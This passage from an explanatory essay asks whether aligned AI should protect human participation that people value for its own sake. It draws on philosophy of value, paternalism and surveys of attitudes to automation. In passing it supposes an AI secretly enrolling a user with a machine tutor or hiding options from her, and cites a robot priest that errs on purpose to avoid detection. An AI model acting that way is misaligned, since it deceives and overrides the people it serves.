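# Should aligned AI protect human participation that people value for its own sake?

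## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Human participation means a person doing a task or providing a service, as opposed to receiving the result. People usually want it for practical reasons, because a person does the job best or because only a person can do it. Some people also want it where a machine would do as well or better. For example, some want a human priest at a funeral, and some cook or play music themselves although they could easily buy something better. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act for people should protect this kind of participation, and how much is worth giving up to protect it, is a question in ethics and economics, and a practical one for the companies that build the systems.

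### A cello lesson

Suppose that Ana, who lives in a small town, wants to learn the cello. An AI tutor could watch and listen as she practises, correct her bowing, and teach her to play a Bach suite in two years for the price of a streaming subscription. A local teacher would need four years and charges more for one lesson than the AI tutor costs for a month. Ana knows this and still wants the teacher. The teacher wants to keep teaching, and several neighbours who don't play an instrument want the town to keep its music teachers.

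Ana is the recipient, the person served. The teacher is the participant, the person who does the work. The neighbours are bystanders, who neither give nor take lessons but care whether people do.

Their wishes raise different moral questions. Ana's is how far anyone helping her should go along with a choice that will leave her poorer and worse at the cello. The evenings and the money are hers, which is a strong reason to go along. The teacher can get what he wants only if pupils turn up, and no pupil owes him that, so his wish raises the question of what, if anything, people owe someone whose skill they no longer need. The neighbours' wish is about how other people live, which philosophers call an external preference. It is far from obvious that such a wish should count at all in deciding how Ana spends her Tuesdays.

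The roles can overlap. Ana is also a participant whenever she plays, because she wants to make the music herself even though recordings of far better cellists cost her almost nothing. People's wishes can also diverge. If Ana took to the AI tutor, the teacher and the neighbours would still want what they want now, and satisfying them would require another customer or a subsidy.

### Why the question waits for capable machines

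As long as the AI tutor teaches worse than a person does, Ana has reason to choose a human teacher simply because she wants to play well. Any further liking she has for human teachers doesn't affect her choice. Something similar holds for whole economies. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), argues that wages have remained a large share of income mainly because people needed human work to produce everything they wanted. That need keeps teachers teaching, however people feel about machines. Once a machine does the job as well, people need some other reason to keep a human in it.

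In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) sort the reasons for human involvement by whether they would still hold if AI improved. Technical reasons would mostly disappear. For example, a food company may need human tasters today, but a machine might one day match their contribution or develop a good recipe without it. Normative and developmental reasons could remain. A physician may have to authorise a treatment because she is accountable for it, a student works through a proof to learn how to do it, and people value some activities for the discovery and growth they bring.

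Fourati and colleagues think the strongest ground is emergence. In some tasks, a person finds out what would count as success only by trying things and reacting to them, so her participation helps define the target. In the cello lesson, Ana may well discover what sound she wants only by playing. That makes her indispensable, but a machine could still replace her teacher. If the machine also teaches better, the remaining reason to keep him is that somebody wants a person there. Fourati and colleagues attach a matching condition to the normative ground, which lasts on the assumption that people continue to value participation.

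Trammell points out that people could still have some work even if machines were better at everything, because it can be more profitable to use the machines for the tasks where their lead is greatest. A teacher who kept his pupils for that reason would keep them because machine time was expensive. Ana turns down a machine tutor that is both better and cheaper, so the price of machine time does not explain her choice.

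By late 2026 AI had reached this point in some kinds of work but not in others. Systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In a survey published in 2025 and cited by Forethought, AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. But Ana's question does not depend on full automation, because it comes up in each trade whenever a machine gets good enough at that trade.

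### The terms

An aligned AI is a system that reliably acts for the people it serves, in line with what they want or value. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, uses a weaker definition, under which the system need only be *trying* to do what the person wants. In his example, an assistant who buys apples for someone, not realizing that they prefer oranges, still counts as aligned. An AI that signed Ana up with the machine tutor because it honestly assumed she cared only about progress would be aligned in Christiano's sense, even though it misjudged what she valued. He adds that an aligned system would consider whether to ask first, given how much the decision matters to the person, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be.

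The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of one thing against another. Whether two things count as different depends on how they are described. Economists commonly compare bundles of goods, and if the good is skill at the cello, a human lesson and a machine lesson that impart the same skill are equivalent. Most philosophers compare propositions, and "Ana learns from a person" is a different proposition from "Ana learns from a machine" even if she ends up playing identically. Only the more detailed description allows for a process preference, which is a preference about how something comes about, or who does it, beyond what the result is like. Distinguishing a process preference from a belief that people teach better takes some care. Sometimes a buyer would not accept a machine's version as the same good. Trammell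 calls such goods human-intrinsic and gives the example of a concert, where part of what it means to put one on is to employ human performers, even if robots could produce live music just as perfectly.

Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means, and final value is the value it has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a series of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, which means it is good for its own sake. If Ana wants a human teacher because a person will shame her into practising, she values the teacher for the sake of her playing. If she simply wants to learn from a person, she may value having a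 human teacher for its own sake.

In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue that a thing can have value for its own sake because of its relations to other things. This bears on human participation because two lessons could match note for note and differ only in who gave them. On a traditional view, that difference could not give one lesson more value for its own sake, since such value depends only on the properties a thing has in itself. The paper's counterexamples are objects that people value for their history. An original work of art stands in a causal relation to the artist that no copy has, and a dress of Princess Diana's is valuable just because it belonged to her. One might object that the dress is only a means to feeling connected with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that the wish for a connection may explain how the attachment came about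 without making the attachment instrumental.

If that answer holds, a teacher's identity can matter for its own sake. Whether it does is still open, because Ana's attachment shows only that she values having a human teacher, not that having one is valuable.

Two theories of what makes a life go well disagree about how far Ana's valuing a human teacher shows that having one is good for her. On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes better to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled, though few philosophers would count every preference a person happens to have. A preference is fulfilled only if what the person wants actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give someone a flawless illusion of writing a great novel. The desire to write one would remain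 unfulfilled. An AI that taught Ana by video under a human name and face would likewise leave her desire for a human teacher unfulfilled, even though she believed she had one.

Perfectionism holds that developing and using human capacities is good for people whether or not they want it. Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* traces the traditional version to the claim that human nature involves a set of capacities and that exercising them is good for humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), other perfectionists start from a list of objective goods rather than from human nature, but all perfectionists deny that such goods are good *because* people desire or enjoy them. Teaching could then be good for the teacher even in a year when he was sick of it. But if developing her musical capacities is good for Ana, a perfectionist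 also has some reason to send her to the better tutor, even if that is not the human teacher.

Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's own choice for that person's good. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, sets three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without that person's consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. An AI would meet all three if it quietly enrolled Ana with the machine tutor to help her progress, or if it hid the tutor from her because it believed people who live alone need human company. A theory of well-being does not by itself justify either act. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being notes that someone could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still forbid all paternalistic interference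 with how people live.

Make-work is work that exists to keep someone occupied, and whose product or performance nobody wants enough to justify its cost. Ana's lessons are slow and expensive, but they are not make-work, because she wants them and pays for them. If every pupil left and the town paid the teacher to sit in an empty practice room, that would be make-work. If the neighbours voted to subsidise lessons for three half-willing pupils, that would be harder to classify. The main worry about protecting participation is that it leads to arrangements like these.

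### The central argument

The simplest case for protecting human participation has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Many people want human participation, in some goods and activities, for its own sake.
2. An AI system acting for people should give weight to what those people want for its own sake.
3. So an AI system acting for people should give weight to human participation.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, which surveys and buying habits can support or undermine. Premise 2 is a moral claim, and it is harder to defend when wishes rest on mistakes or concern other people's lives. The conclusion is modest, because giving a wish weight means counting it as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Someone who accepts the argument could still think that a patient's preference for a human surgeon should give way once the machine's patients survive much more often.

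The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the people who want human participation are the people the AI acts for. The word "people" makes this assumption easy to miss. Ana's personal assistant acts only for Ana, so premise 2 covers her wish for a human teacher but not the teacher's wish for pupils. A system that plans services for the whole town acts for Ana, the teacher and the neighbours, so premise 2 covers all their wishes, including the ones that conflict. The same argument can therefore have different implications for two AI systems in the same town.

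Perfectionists do not need premise 1. If using one's capacities is good for people regardless of what they want, an AI that cares about people's good has a reason to make room for participation that nobody has asked for. This reason applies to more cases than the central argument does, and it carries a greater risk of paternalism.

### Three strengths of "protect"

People who agree that AI should protect human participation may mean quite different things. The weakest reading is that an AI should not override a person's wish for such participation. If Ana asks for a human teacher, her assistant should not book a machine instead or pass one off as a person. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its AI model Claude, leans towards respecting people's choices in general. In its summary of the document, Anthropic describes a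 Claude that would treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

A stronger reading is that an AI should act on the wish when someone expresses it. The assistant makes a real effort to find cello teachers within reach who have places, even though a better tutor is readily available. It can also tell Ana that she will probably progress at half the speed, so that she can take this into account. The assistant does not have to share her taste or think it wise.

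On the strongest reading, an AI should preserve participation even when nobody asks it to. Suppose the town's pupils switch to the AI tutor one by one, each for sensible reasons, until the last cello teacher retires. Systems that only answered requests would have disobeyed no one, but a child who later wanted a human teacher could not have one. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* raises a more general worry of this kind. It argues that safety research concentrates on representing people's values accurately and ignores how those values change, and it calls for research on preserving human agency itself.

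The central argument supports the two weaker readings fairly directly, because both start from a wish that somebody has. The strongest reading, which would keep cello teachers whom no pupil is asking for, needs more than the central argument. Its defenders have to appeal to what people will want later, to the neighbours' external preferences, or to a perfectionist claim about what is good for people. This reading is also the most open to charges of paternalism and make-work, because the AI would be spending the town's money on lessons that nobody has yet asked to take.

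## What it means to want something done by a person

The argument for protecting human participation starts from the claim that many people want it for its own sake. A request for a human teacher, doctor or priest is only weak evidence of that, because people can make the same request for different reasons.

Someone has a process preference for human work if she would rather have a person do the work than a machine, even when the two options would have the same result for her in every other respect. Those respects include the quality of the product, the price, the risk that something goes wrong, what other people think of her, and what becomes of the worker. The strength of the preference is how much worse the human option could get in those respects before she switched to the machine. If Ana would pay up to $40 more for a human lesson than for an otherwise identical machine lesson, the strength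 of her preference is $40 a lesson.

People rarely face such a choice. Ana's machine tutor is cheaper and teaches better, so *r* differs between her options. When she picks the teacher anyway, she may have a process preference, or she may want something else that happens to come with him.

The definition assumes that who did the work can matter separately from the result. Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is the final state alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that state came about. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would love to have the most comfortable chair, but only if somebody leads him to it, and he would not grab it himself. He sits in the same chair either way, so his preference is between comprehensive outcomes. Ana also ranks comprehensive outcomes if she would play equally well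 after either kind of lesson and still prefers one of them.

Sen was writing about who makes a choice, whereas Ana cares about who carries out a task, but his conclusion applies to her too. A person who cares about process can still be choosing what is best by her own standards, so Ana is not irrational merely because she pays extra for the same skill. But if an outcome can include any detail of how it came about, an economist can describe every choice, even a plain mistake, as the pursuit of some preferred outcome. We therefore learn little from calling Ana's choice a process preference until we have ruled out other explanations.

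People can also care about how a thing is made without wanting a person to make it. In *Preferences for Processes*, the legal scholar Douglas Kysar (2004) examined the tendency in trade law, food regulation and commercial speech law to dismiss facts about production that leave no trace in the product. He argued that consumers have many reasons to care about such facts, including harm to workers, animals and the environment. But a clean, fully automated factory would satisfy several of these concerns, so someone who boycotts shirts made in sweatshops need not object to shirts sewn by robots.

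### Six wishes that look the same

Someone may ask for a human being for six other reasons. Each tends to stop mattering when a particular fact about the situation changes, so people can test their motives by imagining that change.

The most obvious reason to want a person to do something is a guess that people do better work. Suppose Ana knew for certain that the AI tutor matched her teacher in everything she could get from a lesson, including patience and tact. If she would then be equally happy with either, her preference for the teacher was a guess about quality. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal, describes a study in which people chose among eyeglass lenses and frames of equal cost. They preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform and of higher quality, but overwhelmingly preferred frames made by human labour. Their choice of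 lenses would presumably reverse if they learned that humans grind better ones. Their choice of frames is more likely to reflect a process preference, although some may have expected handmade frames to look nicer.

People also express themselves through the frames they wear. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found in six studies that consumers favour human over robotic labour more strongly when a product has symbolic value, for instance when it expresses their beliefs or personality. Some of those buyers may want an object that few others have. We can test for this by imagining that handmade frames became as cheap and common as moulded ones. A buyer who then lost interest wanted exclusivity, and a one-off design from a machine might have suited her just as well.

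Ana might also keep her teacher because he would otherwise lose his income. To test for this, suppose the town paid him the same whether or not she came. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, list structure, purpose and meaning among the things workers value besides their wages, so a stricter test would give him those too, perhaps through other pupils. If Ana would then switch to the machine, she had been keeping him for his sake. That is a good reason to keep a teacher, but she could also act on it by sending him money.

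A patient who asks for a human doctor may want someone who can answer for the decision. The perfect-machine test can't show whether she does, because she may want someone to be answerable even for a decision that turns out well. The secret-replacement test works better: we can ask her in advance whether she would mind if, without her knowing, a machine worked out the diagnosis and a doctor checked it and took full responsibility. If she would not mind, she wants accountability, and the physician in Fourati and colleagues' example, who reviews and authorises an AI system's recommendation, provides it. The same test also identifies people who want only the feeling that a person is looking after them, because they would accept a convincing machine as long as they never found out.

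Care for tradition is harder to separate from the wish for a human maker. In *How Traditional Production Shapes Perceptions of Product Quality*, Wilcox, Laporte and Ward (2024) report six experiments on products such as wine, bread and clothing. They found that people rated a product's quality higher when they read that its maker used a traditional method, and explained this by people's belief that the brand benefited society by caring about cultural preservation. Imagine a version of the perfect machine that keeps an old bread recipe in use, next to a baker who has invented a quicker method. Someone who prefers the machine's loaf cares about the recipe. But if the tradition consists partly of people teaching the craft to other people, no machine can keep all of it going, and the wish to preserve it includes a wish for human bakers.

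The last of the six is a wish to do the thing oneself. This is also a process preference, but a different one, because hiring another person frustrates it as much as buying a machine does. Someone who loves mowing her own lawn has as little use for a gardener as for a robot mower. Columbia Business School summarises four studies by Johar and her co-authors on people who find meaning in manual labour. These people were sceptical of autonomous products that would replace their work entirely, but not of automated products that would make it easier. One of the studies separated this sense of meaning from a concern with identity, as when an old-school baker kneads by hand because it marks him as an artisan. One could ask the baker whether he would still knead by hand if no customer ever knew.

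Trying these changes one at a time can mislead. Suppose Ana believes that people teach better and also worries about her teacher's income. If only the quality gap disappeared, she would still keep him for the sake of his income, and if only his income were secure, she would still keep him because she thinks he teaches better. She would pass both tests without having a process preference. She has to imagine all the changes together, which amounts to holding *r* fixed, and this is hard to do. A survey can stipulate a perfect machine, but respondents may still doubt it, which makes it hard to measure how common these preferences are.

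It may also be unclear what the chooser means by "a person". *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay prompted by AI art, argues that putting humans first needs no further justification. But it uses "human" to stand for certain "people-y qualities", which animals have to some degree and friendly aliens might have too. Someone who shares that view would accept an alien cellist, and perhaps one day a machine. The economist Daniel Susskind makes a related point about empathy. A dying patient may want someone to feel her suffering as well as understand it. If so, she wants a conscious companion, who has to be human only as long as machines feel nothing. Another patient might want a fellow human being, who will die too. Both would ask for "a person", but only the second would turn down a conscious machine.

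### When the person is part of the good

In some cases the comparison behind the definition does not apply, because no machine version could have the same result. Suppose a man insults his sister and an AI system sends her a beautifully worded apology without his knowledge. He still has not apologised. Another human being could not have done it for him either, because an apology is the wrongdoer's own acknowledgement of the wrong. Friendship is similar. Being someone's friend means having that particular person care about you, so a replacement, human or not, would at best be a new friend.

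A confession or a chess title needs a person for a different reason, which is that an institution's rules require one. In the Catholic Church only a priest can give sacramental absolution, so a machine could not absolve a penitent even if it listened better than any priest. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but none has become world champion, because the championship is a contest among people. Institutions can change their rules, however. If the chess federation considered admitting programs, its members would have to decide whether they wanted a contest among people, and they could not settle that by appealing to the definition of the title.

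A hand-thrown cup differs from an apology because a machine-made cup is just as much a cup and holds coffee just as well. The potter's work is a feature that some buyers prefer, as they might prefer a particular glaze. The fact that a machine cannot make a *hand-thrown* cup does not put the cup in the same class as the apology, because that is only a matter of naming, and anything could be named this way ("human-delivered parcel"). It helps to describe what the good is for without mentioning who provides it, and then see whether a machine could do that. A machine can make something to drink from, but the purpose of an apology is for the wrongdoer to own up, which cannot be described without mentioning him.

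People can differ on whether a good requires a human. One concertgoer may regard a robot performance as a concert she likes less, while another may not regard it as a concert at all. For the second, the concert is what Trammell calls a human-intrinsic good, though she does not necessarily value it more than the first does. People may also stop wanting a good that machines cannot supply. For example, a person can accept that no chatbot could be her friend and still spend her evenings with one because she finds friendship tiring.

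### Other ways of sorting the reasons

The closest term in economics to a process preference is the "nostalgic" job, which Korinek and Juelfs use for work that goes to people "merely for the fact of being human", even though machines could do it more cheaply and effectively. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They discuss such jobs as an objection to the prospect that labour becomes economically redundant, meaning that machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a human worker alive. They argue that these jobs will survive only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better, and have enough income to pay for human services.

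They doubt that people will keep preferring humans in every such case. Well-calibrated artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane than human ones, and autonomous vehicles might kill far fewer people than human drivers do. They write that insisting on worse human work in such cases "may seem brutish". These examples differ from Ana's lesson because somebody else's preference harms the defendant or the pedestrian. That is a strong objection to acting on the preference, but it does not show that people will stop having it.

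A child who had only known machine tutors could want a human one without longing for any past, so "nostalgic" is not a very good name for the wish to have something done by a person. The reasons for this wish also differ across the three examples. A believer may think the sacrament requires a priest. A defendant may think that only another person has the standing to condemn him. Citizens who elect lawmakers from among themselves take part in governing themselves, which they would not do if they handed legislation to a machine.

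Susskind's classification separates some of these reasons. He identifies three limits that could still leave paid work for humans even if machines outperformed them at every economically useful task. General-equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage, which is Trammell's point that machines may be more profitably employed on other tasks. Preference limits arise because people may like human work for aesthetic reasons, enjoy watching people achieve things, or want empathy. Moral limits come from the belief that a human *ought* to do something, such as sentencing an offender, perhaps because only a human can bear responsibility for it.

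Whether wanting a person to do something is a taste or a moral belief affects how long it is likely to last. Susskind thinks that better results from machines may eventually outweigh a taste for human work, or that people may come to prize a piece of music precisely because an AI composed it. Better results could also weaken a moral belief that depends partly on results. A belief that depends entirely on who makes the decision is more robust, though he expects extraordinary machines to test even that. Tastes and moral beliefs also differ in whom they apply to. Someone who merely likes human waiters doesn't object to others using machines, but someone who thinks that only humans should pass sentence wants a human judge to sentence everyone.

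Comparative advantage does not depend on anyone wanting work done by a human, so it cannot support the central argument. Susskind groups hand-brewed coffee with athletics under preference limits, although a machine could brew the coffee but could not win a race among people. His scheme also leaves out Ana's own playing, because he is interested in paid work.

Fourati and colleagues' normative and developmental grounds include human participation valued for its own sake. But their scheme is about people who work *with* an AI system. It doesn't clearly cover a customer who simply wants another person to serve her, even though the ideas of "nostalgic" jobs and Susskind's preference limits apply best to customers like her.

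### Does emergence need a human worker?

Fourati and colleagues consider emergence the strongest ground. It is supposed to hold even if machines lack nothing and nobody values participation. The argument has four steps.

1. Every task has a target, which is whatever settles what counts as success.
2. In some tasks the target is incomplete when the work begins.
3. In those tasks a person completes or changes the target by reacting to drafts, comparisons and proposals.
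4. So a machine cannot do the whole task without her, however capable it is.

Converting units has a complete target from the start, and a machine can do all of it. In Fourati and colleagues' main example of a task without a complete target, a user asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop, looks at the results, and realizes that they would prefer a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. In the conventional picture, the system improves its images against a fixed target *G*₀. Fourati and colleagues let the target change, and write *G*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*H*ₜ), where *H*ₜ is the history of the exchange up to round *t*, including the images so far and the user's reactions, and Φ is the process that turns this history into the next target. The exchange may only reveal what the user wanted all along, or make a vague aim more precise. In the strongest cases, it replaces the standard of success with a new one.

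Fourati and colleagues answer the objection that a good enough system could foresee the café and draw it straight away. They reply that the user might reject it, having never made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the system wins the user over with an explanation, they count that explanation as part of forming the target, so the collaboration has shrunk to "a single persuasive exchange". They also describe a simple model in which the chance of predicting the exact path of someone's targets falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

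The prediction model proves less than it seems to, because the system can produce a picture that the user will be glad to have without foreseeing the exact path to it, and many paths may lead to such a picture. The reply about persuasion preserves the principle but loses most of the participation, since a person who reads one message and agrees to it has barely taken part.

Even if the argument succeeds, it calls for a human chooser, not a human worker. The café enthusiast participates without drawing anything. Fourati and colleagues limit their account to targets that rest on the participant's own evaluations, and they count occasional approval or correction as participation. Their account therefore doesn't protect an illustrator who used to draw cafés for a living. The chooser and the worker are the same person when someone finds out what she wants by making it, as Ana does at the cello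 and a novelist does while drafting. Otherwise, a hired worker is needed only if the customer wants the worker's judgement to help set the target. A patron might commission a poet partly to find out what the poet thinks is worth writing about. But she then needs a reason to want a poet's judgement rather than a machine's, and emergence does not provide one.

### Three hard cases

If nobody in a concert hall could tell a robot string quartet from human players, Korinek and Juelfs would rightly see a threat to musicians' jobs. Their robot priest makes small deliberate mistakes to avoid detection, and robot musicians could do the same. But listeners can prefer human players without being able to hear the difference. The definition compares two concerts that sound exactly alike, so a listener who would be dismayed to learn the truth has a process preference, and the robots have frustrated it.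 Whether that leaves her worse off if she never finds out depends on one's theory of well-being. A listener who wouldn't mind has no such preference. Ticket sales can't be used to tell the two listeners apart unless the programme states who is playing.

Some listeners might be dismayed by the idea of robots playing, but find that they don't care once they have heard the music and learned that robots played it. We can't tell from their reaction alone whether they discovered that they never really wanted human players or whether the evening changed what they want.

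Suppose four people play a quartet that an AI composed. The question "Did a person do it?" has no single answer, because composing and playing are separate tasks. The definition has to apply to each task with the other held fixed. One listener may come for the risk and skill of live performance and not mind who wrote the notes. Another may listen for what the composer felt, as Susskind describes doing when he marvels at what Mahler must have felt for his wife in the fourth movement of the Fifth Symphony, and for her, human players cannot make up for a machine composer. The same separation applies to apologies. The man who insulted his sister has still apologised if an AI helps with the wording and he sends her words that he understands and means, but it is doubtful that he has if he forwards the text unread.

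The doctor who only delivers a machine's diagnosis is the hardest of the three, because "I want to see a human doctor" can refer to many parts of the visit. A patient who wants a person beside her when she hears bad news gets what she asked for. If she wants someone accountable, she may not get it, because a doctor who cannot check the result, or has no power to reject it, is only nominally accountable. The physician Fourati and colleagues describe, by contrast, reviews the recommendation and could refuse to authorise it. A patient who wants a person to have thought about her case does not get that at all. If the clinic calls all of this "care from a human doctor", she may not find out until she asks the doctor why he thinks she is ill.

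## How many people want human providers, and how firmly

Americans on the whole would let machines take over a majority of occupations if the machines did the work better and for less money. They object on moral grounds to automating about one occupation in eight, including the clergy, childcare and therapy. There is less evidence that people prefer humans when they spend their own money. In the experiment that best isolates this preference, buyers paid no more for a product after learning that a person had designed it. But that experiment sold short computer games, and the other experiments with real payments sold stories, prints and T-shirts. None sold childcare or therapy, so there is little evidence of what people would pay for human providers of the services they feel most strongly about.

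Each of these studies controls for some of the other reasons for wanting a human, such as a belief that people do better work, but not all of them.

### Better, cheaper and still unwelcome

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School accounted for beliefs about quality by asking people about the same jobs twice. *Performance or Principle*, their October 2025 working paper, uses 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from 2,357 US adults. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, people rated each job first with AI as it then was, and then with an imagined AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

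Another 12% of occupations stayed off limits to AI, however well it performed. Friis and Riley attribute this to moral repugnance, a sense that using AI in the job is wrong whatever the benefits. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists occupations from both ends of Friis and Riley's 1-to-7 scale.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
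|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

By subtraction, about 30% of occupations lie in between. People don't support automating them even if a machine could do the work better and more cheaply, but they don't rule it out on principle either.

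Contact with the public does not seem to explain why people want humans in some jobs. Cashiers deal with customers all day, yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute lists them among the jobs where acceptance of AI is ahead of what AI can do. Fraud examiners spend much of their time on records, yet people reject even a capable machine for that job. That objection may have more to do with who has the standing to accuse someone.

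These are percentages of occupations, so they do not show how many people want a human provider. An occupation can be in the 58% even if a large minority objects to automating it, and some believers may accept a machine even though the clergy's average score is 5.91.

The 12% also doesn't measure how often people have a process preference. It could be too high, because Friis and Riley's question rules out doubts about quality and price but not the wish for someone accountable or concern for the worker's livelihood. Some respondents may also not have believed that a machine therapist could be better, even though the question told them to imagine one. The list also includes athletes, although a race between machines would be a different event. But the figure could also be too low, because people can want a human for themselves without thinking it wrong for others to use a machine.

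*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 94–96% of Friis and Riley's respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work. So a therapist who consults an AI between sessions would probably meet much less resistance than an AI therapist.

### Objections that better results would not change

Friis and Riley's respondents judged one occupation at a time. De Mello and colleagues studied moral opposition to AI more generally, and found that a majority of AI's opponents said they would not change their minds even if a particular application proved safe and beneficial. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, calls this attitude "consequence insensitive".

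Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes two further findings. People who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others, so their attitudes to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions reduced to a single underlying factor. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's moralization score also predicted a 42% drop in their use of AI, even where using it would have benefited them. The moral view preceded the behaviour by up to 573 days, which makes it less likely that people adopted it to excuse a habit. They may, however, already have been avoiding AI when the researchers first measured their views.

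The single factor suggests that much of this opposition is aversion to AI rather than a wish for a human provider. Someone who rejects AI in art, law and romance might be content with a machine that doesn't use AI, such as a vending machine, or with no service at all. Protecting human teachers would please such a person only because it kept AI out of the classroom.

In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, the researchers take shifting justifications as a sign that opponents are feeling rather than thinking. That may be true of someone whose reasons fail one after another. But indifference to consequences is not in itself a mistake. If a woman believes that only a fellow citizen may sentence an offender, a machine's lower error rate gives her no reason to change her mind. Inzlicht himself accepts that people need some such principles, though he thinks they can easily mislead.

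Some apparently principled objections to AI weaken in certain circumstances. Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) asked 578 people to rate how morally acceptable it was for different agents to perform a task such as diagnosing cancer, and varied the details of each case. People judged using AI less acceptable than employing a human, but they judged it more leniently when the organization using it had high status. If they had cared only about whether a human or an AI performed the task, the organization's status should have made no difference.

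### What people would hand over in their own lives

Questions about whole occupations invite people to judge on everyone's behalf, whereas *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults about their own tasks. The survey covered 45 tasks across nine areas of life. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

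Respondents chose "none" in 16.0% of cases, "the entire amount" in 15.0%, and something in between in the rest. The refusal rate was 31.8% for mental health and emotional support, but only 10.4% for travel and 9.7% for learning. Therapy and emotional support stand out both when people judge an occupation and when they consider their own needs.

People who answered "none" in this survey may have wanted to do the task themselves rather than have a human provider do it. Someone who doesn't have an AI write her journal usually writes it herself, and the same goes for studying or planning a workout. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted little or no automation for their reasons, with options including the consequences of mistakes, privacy, the need for empathy and enjoyment of the task. The answers would have distinguished several wishes that can lead to the same rating, but the paper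 does not report them.

It found that, on five-point scales and after adjustment for other factors, each extra point of trust in the AI went with wanting 0.47 points more automation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with wanting 0.08 points less. The second figure reflects the wish to do things oneself, but the association with trust is about six times as strong. That fits Friis and Riley's finding that most resistance concerns performance.

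People trusted a human worker (3.41 on average) and a human-AI team (3.43) about equally, and both more than an AI agent (3.02). Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. When people described in their own words how the AI should do the task, 66.2% of the usable answers included a request for help or collaboration, but only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override.

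The sample probably understates refusal in the wider population, because everyone in it had used AI before and 61.9% had a positive or very positive attitude toward it.

### The same work under two labels

Respondents can say they want a human without giving anything up, and they may guess which answer sounds better. Researchers avoid the direct question in label experiments, where they show people the same work, tell some that a person made it and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many of these experiments. The AI label lowered people's liking for paintings and their ratings of the paintings' beauty, profundity and worth. It had similar effects on music and on the credibility of news headlines. It lowered ratings even among people who said they could not tell the two kinds of work apart. Ratings also fell when people first rated an image without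 knowing who made it and then learned that an AI had.

The picture is identical in both groups, so a difference in the work itself can't explain the gap. But the label may change what people believe about the work, for instance by making them look for errors or assume it took no effort. Beauty ratings could also miss the preference of someone who finds both pictures equally beautiful but wants only one on her wall because she cares about the maker for the maker's sake.

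The effect also depends on what people are comparing. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people valued art with a human label more highly when they saw it alongside AI art. The same work got no such boost when it had no label and nothing mentioned AI. *Struggle Premium*, a 2026 survey paper on creative work, cites research that similarly found people raised their valuation of human art rather than lowering their valuation of AI art. If the boost comes from contrast, a human label should be worth most in a market full of AI work. Art made with some AI help might not get the boost, though, since *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that the bias against AI-labelled art persisted when the AI was only an aid.

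In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested what people do. They gave 654 participants a short story labelled as written by a human or an AI, and used real incentives to measure how much money and work participants would give to finish it. The AI label lowered participants' assessments of the story but made no difference to how long they spent reading, how much they would pay or how much work they would do. When the researchers asked afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for the same story if an AI had written it, according to the technology magazine Stuff (2025).

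One explanation is that people don't know what they prefer. Another is that the question after the experiment invited people to compare two authors, while the decision to pay concerned a single story. Shoppers often see only one product at a time and may never make the comparison. The design also has a weakness, because people halfway through a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. Abel and Johnson's result is therefore better evidence about finishing a story than about which book people would choose from a shelf.

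### A person or a rarity?

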